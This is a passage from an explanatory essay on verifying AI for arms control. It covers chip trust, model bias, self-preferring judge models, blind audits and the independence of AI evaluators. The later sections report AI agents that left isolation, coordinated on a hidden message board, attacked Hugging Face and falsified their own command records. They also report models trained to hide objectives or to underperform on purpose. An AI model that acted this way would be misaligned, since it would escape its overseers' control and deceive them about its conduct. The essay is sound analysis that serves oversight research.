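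The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser tried to make the warhead-measuring device itself simpler. In 2019 they described one built around the 6502, a 1975 processor that powered the Apple II home computer. It has only about 3,500 transistors, so specialists can photograph the chip under a microscope and trace its circuits. The chip's designers could hardly have expected anyone to inspect warheads with it, so they are unlikely to have hidden a way to rig inspections in it. Both sides can buy old copies from many sellers, although they still have to check that nobody has put a new chip in an old casing.

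### Why advanced chips are the hard case

A 1975 processor can sort radiation readings into groups, but it can't run a large AI model. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread across dozens of layers. According to Harack and colleagues, no known technique can image them all without destroying the chip. A laboratory could in theory photograph and strip away one layer at a time, but it is unclear whether this would work in practice. Specialists would then have to show that the photographs matched the declared design, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

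Inspectors who destroy a sample of chips learn little about the rest, because nobody knows how to prove that two advanced chips are identical. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, and inspectors destroy 100 at random. They have only about a 0.6 percent chance of missing every altered chip if there are 500, but a 99 percent chance if there is just one. One altered chip may be enough for an attacker if it gives access to data that a whole group of chips is processing.

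Inspectors could instead watch the factory, but this could expose trade secrets. Companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced ones, keep their lead partly through such secrets, and their home governments would treat losing them as an economic and even a military threat. A Chinese inspector who saw enough to confirm that TSMC had added nothing to a chip would also learn much about how TSMC makes chips. Inspecting the factory would therefore recreate the transparency-security tradeoff that an AI verifier was supposed to avoid.

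Honest manufacture would not be enough either, since chips can contain accidental flaws. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in confidential computing and related features from Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip is made. Replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

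### Three ways around the problem

Laboratories can inspect chips made with old enough manufacturing methods. These chips are too slow for large AI models but fast enough for a camera or a tamper sensor. A device that fingerprints network traffic needs more computing power, because AI chips that work together exchange enormous amounts of data. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest placing such devices at the edge of a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips. The verifying party would then have no record of what the chips inside the pod sent to one another.

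States could also seal untrusted AI chips inside an enclosure and control what enters and leaves, without knowing exactly what is in the chips. Scher and Thiergart consider one version especially promising, in which a secure processor works alongside the AI chip and checks what it does. The casing could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one form in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

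Enclosures move the problem to a simpler device but create new work. AI chips often fail, so an inspector might have to attend every repair. Precise monitoring could require one device for each AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Baker and colleagues add that a device that monitors all the traffic between AI chips would require changes to proprietary hardware. A dishonest owner could still smuggle data out in ordinary-looking output, for example in the last digits of timestamps.

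The third option is watched production, in which inspectors from both sides would follow a chip from the factory to the data center. This is most realistic for older factories, whose methods are less sensitive. For the newest chips, trade secrets are again an obstacle. Chips with new security features would also take several years to make up a meaningful share of those in use.

### Four possible builders

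A single state could probably build a verifier fastest, since it would not have to agree on the design with anyone. CargoScan shows that a rival may accept such a machine if the rival can restrict how inspectors use it. But the Soviet Union only had to limit what an X-ray machine could see, whereas Estia would have to let Norland's machine examine everything and trust that the data would be deleted. American technicians reportedly hid an antenna in UNSCOM's camera relays even though Iraqi agents kept taking the relays apart, and an advanced chip has far more places to hide something.

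A neutral third state has less reason to cheat, but hardly any neutral state can make advanced chips. It would probably buy them from one of the rivals or a rival's ally, and could then vouch for the building and the staff but not the chips. A supplier that appears neutral may also secretly work for one side. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, partly on the strength of Swiss neutrality. In 2020 the Washington Post reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so the agencies could read the messages. Harack and colleagues suggest using several neutral data centers in different countries, which would help against a corrupt operator but not against compromised chips if every center used the same ones.

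A joint team lets engineers from both sides see the whole design and object to anything suspicious. American and Soviet technical teams worked together like this on nuclear verification. Harack and colleagues also propose publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws. For simple devices this is the most convincing approach, but it is slow, and the team still has to choose a factory. Each government also learns where the system is weak and may prefer to keep a flaw for its own use.

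Each side could instead build its own system. Harack and colleagues argue for parallel checks by calculating that a cheater with a 20 percent chance of getting past one system and a 5 percent chance of getting past another has only a 1 percent chance of getting past both. This assumes that the systems are independent, which they would not be if both used chips from the same factory. Each extra system near Estia's data also adds another possible leak.

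Two systems may also disagree. This causes little difficulty with fingerprints, because the strings either match or they don't. Harack and colleagues suggest that devices from Norland, Estia and a third party could fingerprint the same traffic and raise an alarm at any mismatch, with only Estia's device copying the data. But when judging whether a model is dangerous, two systems could easily give different answers even if neither was rigged, and the governments would again argue over whose system to trust.

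A mixture seems most promising for the fingerprinting devices. A joint team could design them around older chips, and each side could make its own copies and let the other dismantle a random sample. For the neutral data center, the two sides could run every test on both American and Chinese chips and accept a verdict only when the results matched. A rigged chip could then block a verdict but not forge one by itself. This would be expensive, and either side could still prevent an unwelcome verdict by rigging its own chips to give different results.

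### The OpenMined demonstration

Three organizations have already tried a small version of what would happen inside a neutral data center: OpenMined (a nonprofit that develops privacy software), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), and the AI company Anthropic. OpenMined published an account in December 2024. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports that the participants showed how each side could inspect the code before it ran on private data from more than one organization. Each organization's data stayed hidden from the others. An evaluator could thus test a company's model without seeing its inner workings, and the company would not see the test questions.

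Harack thinks that companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today for commercial models and other work of low to medium sensitivity. That seems reasonable if both trust the chip's maker. He does not think it would be safe for state secrets, because confidential computing was not designed to withstand a great power determined to break it. Nvidia does not intend the version in its Hopper chips, such as the H100, to resist sophisticated physical attacks. A state that hosts the chips in its own data center could attack them physically for months unless inspectors or sensors monitored them.

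The participants in the demonstration were cooperating, so it could not show what would happen if one of them tried to steal data or fake a result. They also had little reason to suspect that the chip's designer was working for an enemy, a possibility China would have to consider with an Nvidia chip and the United States with one from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. The demonstration covered only the last steps of the larger design. It showed that an outsider can test a model without seeing it, but not that a company has submitted the model it actually uses or that it has no others.

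Starting small has worked in nuclear arms control. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. But confidential computing would need much more hostile testing before rivals could rely on it. Baker and colleagues report that even companies that pay outsiders to find flaws in their hardware rarely offer more than $100,000 for a critical one. A government that wanted to read a rival's military models would value the same flaw far more and would have a strong reason not to report it.

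## Who would train and audit the model inside a verifier

Two rivals that trusted the hardware would still have to trust the AI model that reads the evidence and produces a result. Nobody can yet examine a model well enough to be sure how it will behave. Recent tests have found that models treat countries unevenly and that models acting as judges favor their own answers. Auditors can measure both faults, but they have much more trouble detecting behavior that someone has deliberately hidden. In one blind test, auditors classified only one of five models correctly.

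Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program, and an inspector can read them. In a warhead detector, for example, one line of code might turn on a red light when a radiation reading passes a set value. The developers of a learned model choose its data and training method instead of writing its rules. Training then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. Norland and Estia could each have a copy of the weights, and neither could tell from reading them what the model would report about a pesticide plant.

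Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to translate models' internal workings into terms people understand, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Two governments' specialists could therefore study the same weights and disagree in good faith.

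One advantage of a model over a human inspectorate is that it is easier to test for bias between countries. Anyone with access to the model can run thousands of tests that keep the evidence the same, swap the names of the countries, and check whether the reports change. Outsiders can seldom test a human monitoring body this way.

### National and political slant

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) ran this test on seven models from American, European and Chinese developers. They invented violations of international law, such as war crimes, and gave each model every case twice, swapping which country was the attacker and which was the victim. The model had to classify the act, rate its severity or argue for one side. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored from 0 to 15 how unevenly each pair of answers treated the two countries.

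Two long answers always differ a little, so the researchers also tested fictional countries and peaceful pairs such as France and Germany for comparison. All seven models were more uneven about countries in conflict or tension than about the comparison countries, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The scores were worst for China and Taiwan, followed by Russia and Ukraine. In 22 percent of its cases about countries in conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model, dismissed the case as factually wrong when one country was the attacker but accepted it when the names were reversed. A verifier with this fault might ignore a tip about one country and investigate the same tip about another.

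The judge could have been biased too. A second judge, from a Chinese developer, gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher but ranked the seven models almost identically, and hiding the country names from the first judge made little difference. The test is therefore better for comparing how even-handed the models are than for deciding whether any of them is even-handed enough for a treaty.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models and found no pattern of models favoring their own country. The researchers wrote requests for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else, and varied the nationalities of the two parties. Models from both countries tended to be slightly more willing to help when the American side would lose power, but refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

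A panel of one American and one Chinese model might thus share a slant instead of canceling it. But Martorell and colleagues measured only refusals to help. The legal cases in *Poli-Bias* are closer to a verifier's work, and in those cases the developer's country did seem to matter for some models. Two Qwen models were 1.6 and 2.4 points more uneven about cases involving China than about other conflicts. The parties would have to test the specific model they meant to use on the countries it would judge.

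They would also have to agree on what counts as bias. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) gave four models a neutral description of a historical event and asked them to choose between two countries' accounts of it, or to say that both were equally right or wrong. The paper reports clear political bias. However, one country's account is sometimes more accurate, so preferring it isn't necessarily a fault. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) defines bias as the distance between a country's actual characteristics and the model's picture of them, on the ground that countries behave differently.

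Under that definition, an unbiased model could treat a state that previously hid weapons with more suspicion than others. Equal treatment seems the better standard for findings, because rivals would otherwise have to agree on each other's character before they could test anything. A state's record is more relevant to where inspectors should look first.

### Judges that favor their own answers

A verifier would often have to grade the output of other models. If an agreement bans models that help people make biological weapons, something has to read thousands of answers and decide which ones gave real help. Developers already use AI models as judges for this kind of work.

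Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed that same answer, so the answer's quality alone doesn't explain the difference. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, including the models whose answers ranked among the weakest.

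Stricter criteria do not reliably stop language models from favoring their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models as judges on yes-or-no criteria that a computer program could check, such as whether a text contained commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, though its mistakes were rare, since it judged about 97 percent of the criteria correctly overall. A majority vote among five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

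Judges also favor answers from models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of somewhat older models, with no judge grading its own answers. A family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from other judges. Changing the mix of judges changed 18.5 percent of the results compared with a balanced panel. In 55 percent of comparisons, the judges picked a different winner when the same two answers appeared in reverse order.

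A small bias in the judge model could decide which state is found in breach. Suppose a treaty allows a model to fail up to 5 percent of its safety tests, and Norland's and Estia's models both fail 6 percent. A judge model related to Norland's misses a quarter of that model's failures but only a tenth of Estia's. It would report failure rates of 4.5 percent for Norland and 5.4 percent for Estia, so only Estia would be found in breach.

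Removing stylistic cues and hiding authorship may partly correct the family preference. Awuni and colleagues found that much of this preference correlated with how predictable the judge found the text, which suggests that familiar style is part of the cause. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style by having ten models judge selections from a shared list of story requirements. With authorship hidden, the judges no longer favored their own selections. When the researchers added labels, the judges raised the scores of selections labeled as their own and lowered the rest, regardless of which model had made them.

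In the medical experiment, by contrast, revealing the authors slightly weakened self-preference, so the effect of labels may depend on the task. A verifier should still do better if it judges evidence in a fixed format with the source hidden. This is practical for test scores and inventories, but a satellite image or a long technical answer will usually reveal its source.

### Behavior that someone has hidden on purpose

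Slant and self-preference can arise unintentionally. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides deliberate attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion takes three forms: a systematic political bias, a backdoor that produces harmful conduct only in response to a particular trigger, and a secret loyalty that makes the model pursue the attacker's interests across many situations. Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the easiest of the three to detect and think current models lack the abilities a sophisticated secret loyalty would require.

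Research shows that deliberately hidden behavior can escape standard tests. Even when a test finds a problem, intent is hard to establish. If a verifier is lenient toward Norland, the test results look the same whether a Norland engineer arranged it or the training data happened to contain more of Norland's newspapers. Estia would probably assume that an engineer arranged it.

### What blind audits have found

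In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. The model had learned to please the automated graders used in AI training, even by exploiting their errors. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. According to *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), the tools included prompting and methods for examining the model's internal workings. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. The team without the weights and data did not find it.

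This suggests that auditors need much more than the ability to chat with a model. But only one team lacked access to the weights and training data, and it might have failed for other reasons. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the data helped more, because the successful teams had both. A state that offered its rival the weights but kept the data secret could be withholding the more useful of the two.

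*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) required auditors to clear innocent models as well, which the teams in the previous experiment did not have to do. The project involved the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI. One group prepared five models, of which two deliberately underperformed on some tests and three were harmless. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and accused all three harmless ones. After 80 more hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right. Random guessing would have gotten two or three right on average.

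The experiment involved only one team of auditors, so it gives no reliable error rate. But it resembles the situation between rivals, because one group was trying to fool the other. The three false accusations would matter as much as the miss, since each could wreck an agreement that its parties were keeping.

Taylor and colleagues were better at repairing the underperforming models than at identifying them. Training an underperforming model on a single correct example restored its full performance every time. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was a poor way to identify the underperforming ones. They warn that models that underperform for other reasons may be harder to restore. Still, the parties to a shared verifier need a sound model more than they need to identify a culprit, so they could train every candidate this way without accusing anyone.

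Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that could repeat the work many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted a success if any was right. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with an ordinary chat interface and 58 percent with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts. Averaged over all tools, its success rate ranged from 51 percent for the easiest group of models to 22 percent for the hardest.

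Tools for looking inside the models helped in some cases but did worse than the best prompting tools. This weakens the case that access to weights matters most, though it provides little evidence about the value of training data, which the agent did not get. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger auditor might find more. But ten guesses is a generous allowance, since an auditor who told Estia's government that its model had one of ten possible faults would not persuade anyone.

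### Safeguards in training and use

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four defenses: securing the systems used to train and run the model, auditing the training data, auditing the model itself, and monitoring it in use on the assumption that it may be compromised. They focus mainly on protecting American developers and agencies from outside attackers and disloyal insiders. If rivals relied on the same model, the developer would also be a suspect, so each defense would have to work with both sides taking part.

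The two sides could choose the training data together, and each could veto anything it distrusted. But large models are trained on more text than any team could read, so in practice the parties would rely on automatic filters and on records of where each file came from. If Norland vetoed every text that criticized it and Estia did the same, the training data would contain little about the disputes the model had to judge.

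A full training record would let a rival check that the declared data produced the model. The record would contain the code, the settings, the data in the order of use, and copies of the weights saved at regular stages. The rival would start from one saved copy, repeat the next stage of training, and see whether the result matched the next copy. If the record has 1,000 stages and somebody tampered with ten of them, a rival that repeats 50 stages at random has about a 60 percent chance of missing all ten. If only one stage is false, the chance of missing it is 95 percent.

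A verifier might not need to be as large as the most advanced models, and if it were small enough, each side could repeat the whole training. Different chips often give slightly different results, so the parties would have to either tolerate small mismatches or use the same type of chip, which one side might suspect of being corrupted. Even a perfect match would prove only that the declared data and code produced the model. If the data were slanted, both sides would get the same slanted model.

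Each side could also audit the finished model. A jointly trained verifier need not contain either state's secrets, so Norland and Estia could each take a copy home and test it in private. An auditor who found a fault could publish the input that caused it, and the other side could reproduce the result, which is rarely possible with a complaint about a human inspector. But a state that found a fault in its own favor would have a strong incentive not to report it. Estia could also use its copy to practice, adjusting a false declaration until the model accepted it. Withholding the weights from both sides would prevent this, but auditors would then have roughly the same access as the team that failed in 2025.

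After the audits, the parties would freeze the model so that nobody could swap in another version. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights would reveal any change. They would also have to freeze the model's written instructions and the thresholds for raising an alarm, because changing either could change the verdicts even if the weights stayed the same. To check that the frozen model gave a particular answer, they could use Harack and colleagues' proposed method for checking AI use in data centers. The operator saves and fingerprints a complete record of each exchange, and the other side chooses some exchanges at random to repeat. Exact repetition is technically difficult, but Harack and colleagues think it is possible.

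A frozen model goes out of date, and the inspected party has longer to learn what the model misses. The parties would have to update it, and even a small update could introduce a new fault. They could rerun the tests for slant and self-preference automatically after each change, but a search for hidden behavior takes much longer. If it took six months, the parties would meanwhile be using either an old model or an unaudited one. A state that expected an update to expose it could also prolong the audit.

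Human staff can catch some of the model's errors during use by checking the violations it reports against the original evidence. They would not catch violations it fails to report this way. To find those, staff would have to examine a random sample of the material the model had passed as harmless, and the sample could easily miss a rare violation.

### Who checks the auditor's tests

Auditing a shared verifier is easier than testing a model that its owner wants to keep secret. Norland's secret tests of Estia's military model could probe for military secrets, such as the camouflage pattern, so somebody has to check the tests. If the checking software is public, Norland can disguise its tests to get past it. If the software is secret, it might itself do something improper, so somebody has to check it too.

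Estia's right to refuse a suspicious test is of limited help, because it can't judge the parts it isn't allowed to see, and refusing a legitimate test would make it look guilty. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to go back and forth over similar tests of secret code, and say it is unclear where that would end. They suggest five partial solutions. Only neutral human assessors could end the back-and-forth, and only if both sides trusted them. The other four solutions make cheating harder or riskier.

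Public checking software needs no further check because everyone can read it. Norland can also read it and try to work around it, but doing so takes effort and might fail.

Several governments and institutions could instead each develop private tests and compare the results. Norland would then have to fool all of them. But the tests might all miss the same problem, and if their results conflicted, the parties would have to examine the tests themselves and perhaps bring in people to read them.

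Randomly swapping in openly developed material works only if Norland has declared very precisely what each test is for. It also seems better at catching a wholly dishonest test than a partly dishonest one. Five military questions among a thousand honest ones would hardly change the overall result, so the swap would probably miss them.

Surprise checks look more promising. Norland would fingerprint its tests, so that it could no longer change them, before seeing the software that would check them. It would then have to either run the check and risk exposure, or refuse a plainly harmless request in front of other governments. This avoids having to choose between public and secret checks, because the check stays secret only until Norland has committed itself. However, each check works only once, so somebody has to keep writing new ones. An agreement could also subject old tests to all future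 checks, which would leave Norland at risk of exposure years later, but any check finds only what its author thought to look for.

Neutral assessors could read the secret tests in full and look for anything that did not belong. The parties would have agreed to take the assessors' word, so no further auditor would be needed to check them. Governments could try to influence the assessors through their jobs and budgets, as governments have done with other inspectors. The assessors would also know one side's secret tests and perhaps the other side's secret models, which would make them as attractive to intelligence services as UNSCOM's inspectors were.

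## Who pays and controls today's AI evaluators

The neutral assessors a treaty would need do not exist yet, but several organizations already test AI models and report what they find. Two are government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Others are private, such as METR, a nonprofit that investigated OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2026 and now has staff working inside Anthropic. Other parties, usually companies or governments with a stake in the results, control much of what these evaluators need, including appointments, money, access and permission to publish.

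### An American agency tests Chinese models

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

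According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of prompting a model meant to get around its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

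Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the word "adversary" to the report, so it presented Lutnick's framing to readers as part of the agency's evaluation.

The obvious objection is that a US agency was judging a Chinese competitor. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI is also the American AI industry's main contact in government. NIST describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. Chinese officials would not accept an agency with that role as a verifier.

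The objection is stronger against some findings than others. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so its engineers could run their own jailbreak tests on the same models and dispute the 94 percent figure, but they can't repeat CAISI's private benchmarks. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That may well be accurate, but a test that covers only Chinese narratives can embarrass only the Chinese side, and the key findings include no matching test for the American government's narratives.

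The claim that DeepSeek's models cost more to use also rests on a comparison of just two models. CAISI found one American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35 percent less on average. Comparing a different pair could have produced a different result.

CAISI's later reports include findings that an agency bent on discrediting Chinese AI would probably have left out. According to NIST, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. In July 2026 CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at its release, and that it might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models (NIST, 2026). However, the full assessment also gave Z.ai's revenue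 and stock market value, which are public but relate more to commercial rivalry than to safety.

### The British comparison

In July 2026, AISI published its own study of Chinese models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It concluded that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

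CAISI's and AISI's results for DeepSeek V4-Pro are compatible, and they give no reason to think CAISI slanted its estimate. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put the model about eight months behind the leading American models. On AISI's short tasks, it matched a model released only five months earlier. But CAISI's figure covers general capability, whereas AISI tested only hacking. In AISI's simulated company network, V4-Pro also did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in hacking.

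The larger difference is in presentation. AISI described the benefits of open-weight models, such as letting users keep their data private, and said its own setup had probably slightly underestimated them. It also reported that one attempt at the simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI had compared different models the year before, so both institutes could be right about cost, but each report, read alone, gives the opposite impression from the other.

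AISI is a useful check on CAISI, although it isn't neutral between Washington and Beijing. Britain is an American ally, and AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which an American company owns. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, and published results a week after its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate set of 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the strongest models managed in 20 tasks on average. The institutes said their overall score for Kimi K3 was less certain than the others because it rested on a single benchmark. Working together helps the institutes catch each other's mistakes, but both could still be biased toward the same side.

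Political control can also affect whether a result is published. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but the results "languish[ed] internally for months" while the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. This is the recollection of one person, who wants the government to test Chinese models faster. If it is right, the department could choose which accurate findings to release, and outsiders have no list of unpublished tests to compare them with.

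### METR's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research examine the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

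OpenAI chose the period the investigators could cover. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry, or its plans to prevent a repetition. The investigators had planned to spend two days on the premises but spent six. They had no power to demand anything, but after they pointed out gaps in the data in their draft reports, OpenAI went beyond the original terms by inviting them back twice and supplying more data.

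METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. METR says the report notes anything else OpenAI removed that was important to its conclusions.

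METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing to redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI didn't need to threaten anyone for this to happen. Refusing payment removes only part of the problem, because METR still depends on AI companies for its next invitation, much as the Gujarat auditors depended on factories for their next fee.

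The agents' records were also hard to check, as they would be for an AI verifier. The agents had worked out how to falsify records of their own commands, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. The three investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable".

### What became of the September pledges

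On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within an AI company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access". Each company then chose its own evaluators and negotiated terms with them. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

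Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR had begun work. OpenAI named four organizations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models secretly work against their developers), Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behavior) and Goodfire (a company that examines models' internal workings). The terms of these arrangements differ a good deal.

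| Evaluator and host | Who pays | Limits on access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR does not take payment for such work, under its standard policy | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited than METR's | More limited rights than METR's |
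| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing | OpenAI decides on each request | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on unreleased models stay private |

METR has the strongest terms. Six of its employees have Anthropic equipment and offices, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks and incidents, but the right to publish those findings is worth less if the supporting evidence has to stay confidential.

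METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR described the kinds of evidence removed and warned that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Without seeing that evidence, other experts can't check whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

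Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Evaluators can still have other ties to that company. Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a customer, but the managers of the joint business would still have a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

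OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. In return, Transluce can say publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to a board safety committee at the foundation behind OpenAI, so managers can't keep an embarrassing result to themselves.

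Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

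In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms broke Altman's pledge. He also said Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that its host might buy has an interest in staying on good terms with that host, even if it has turned down one approach.

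Employees may also have become more cautious about talking to outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. As in Ian Henderson's case at the OPCW, punishment may discourage people from reporting problems even if the breach of confidentiality was real.

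### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The companies have a good argument for being closely involved in evaluations. Only they can supply unreleased models and training records, and few outsiders understand their systems as well as their own engineers. An outsider who tests only the finished model could easily miss a failure that happened during training. Anthropic also argues that publishing everything could help malicious users as well as competitors. An evaluator working inside the company can at least see the material and tell the public whether it supports the company's claims.

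None of this requires the company to select its own evaluator, but the White House accord of September 29, 2026, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed, leaves that choice to the companies. The voluntary accord calls on them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and CNBC observed that questions of funding and access remained open. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its new program as support for its commitments under the accord. A company can therefore apparently meet those commitments with evaluators it picked and terms it negotiated.

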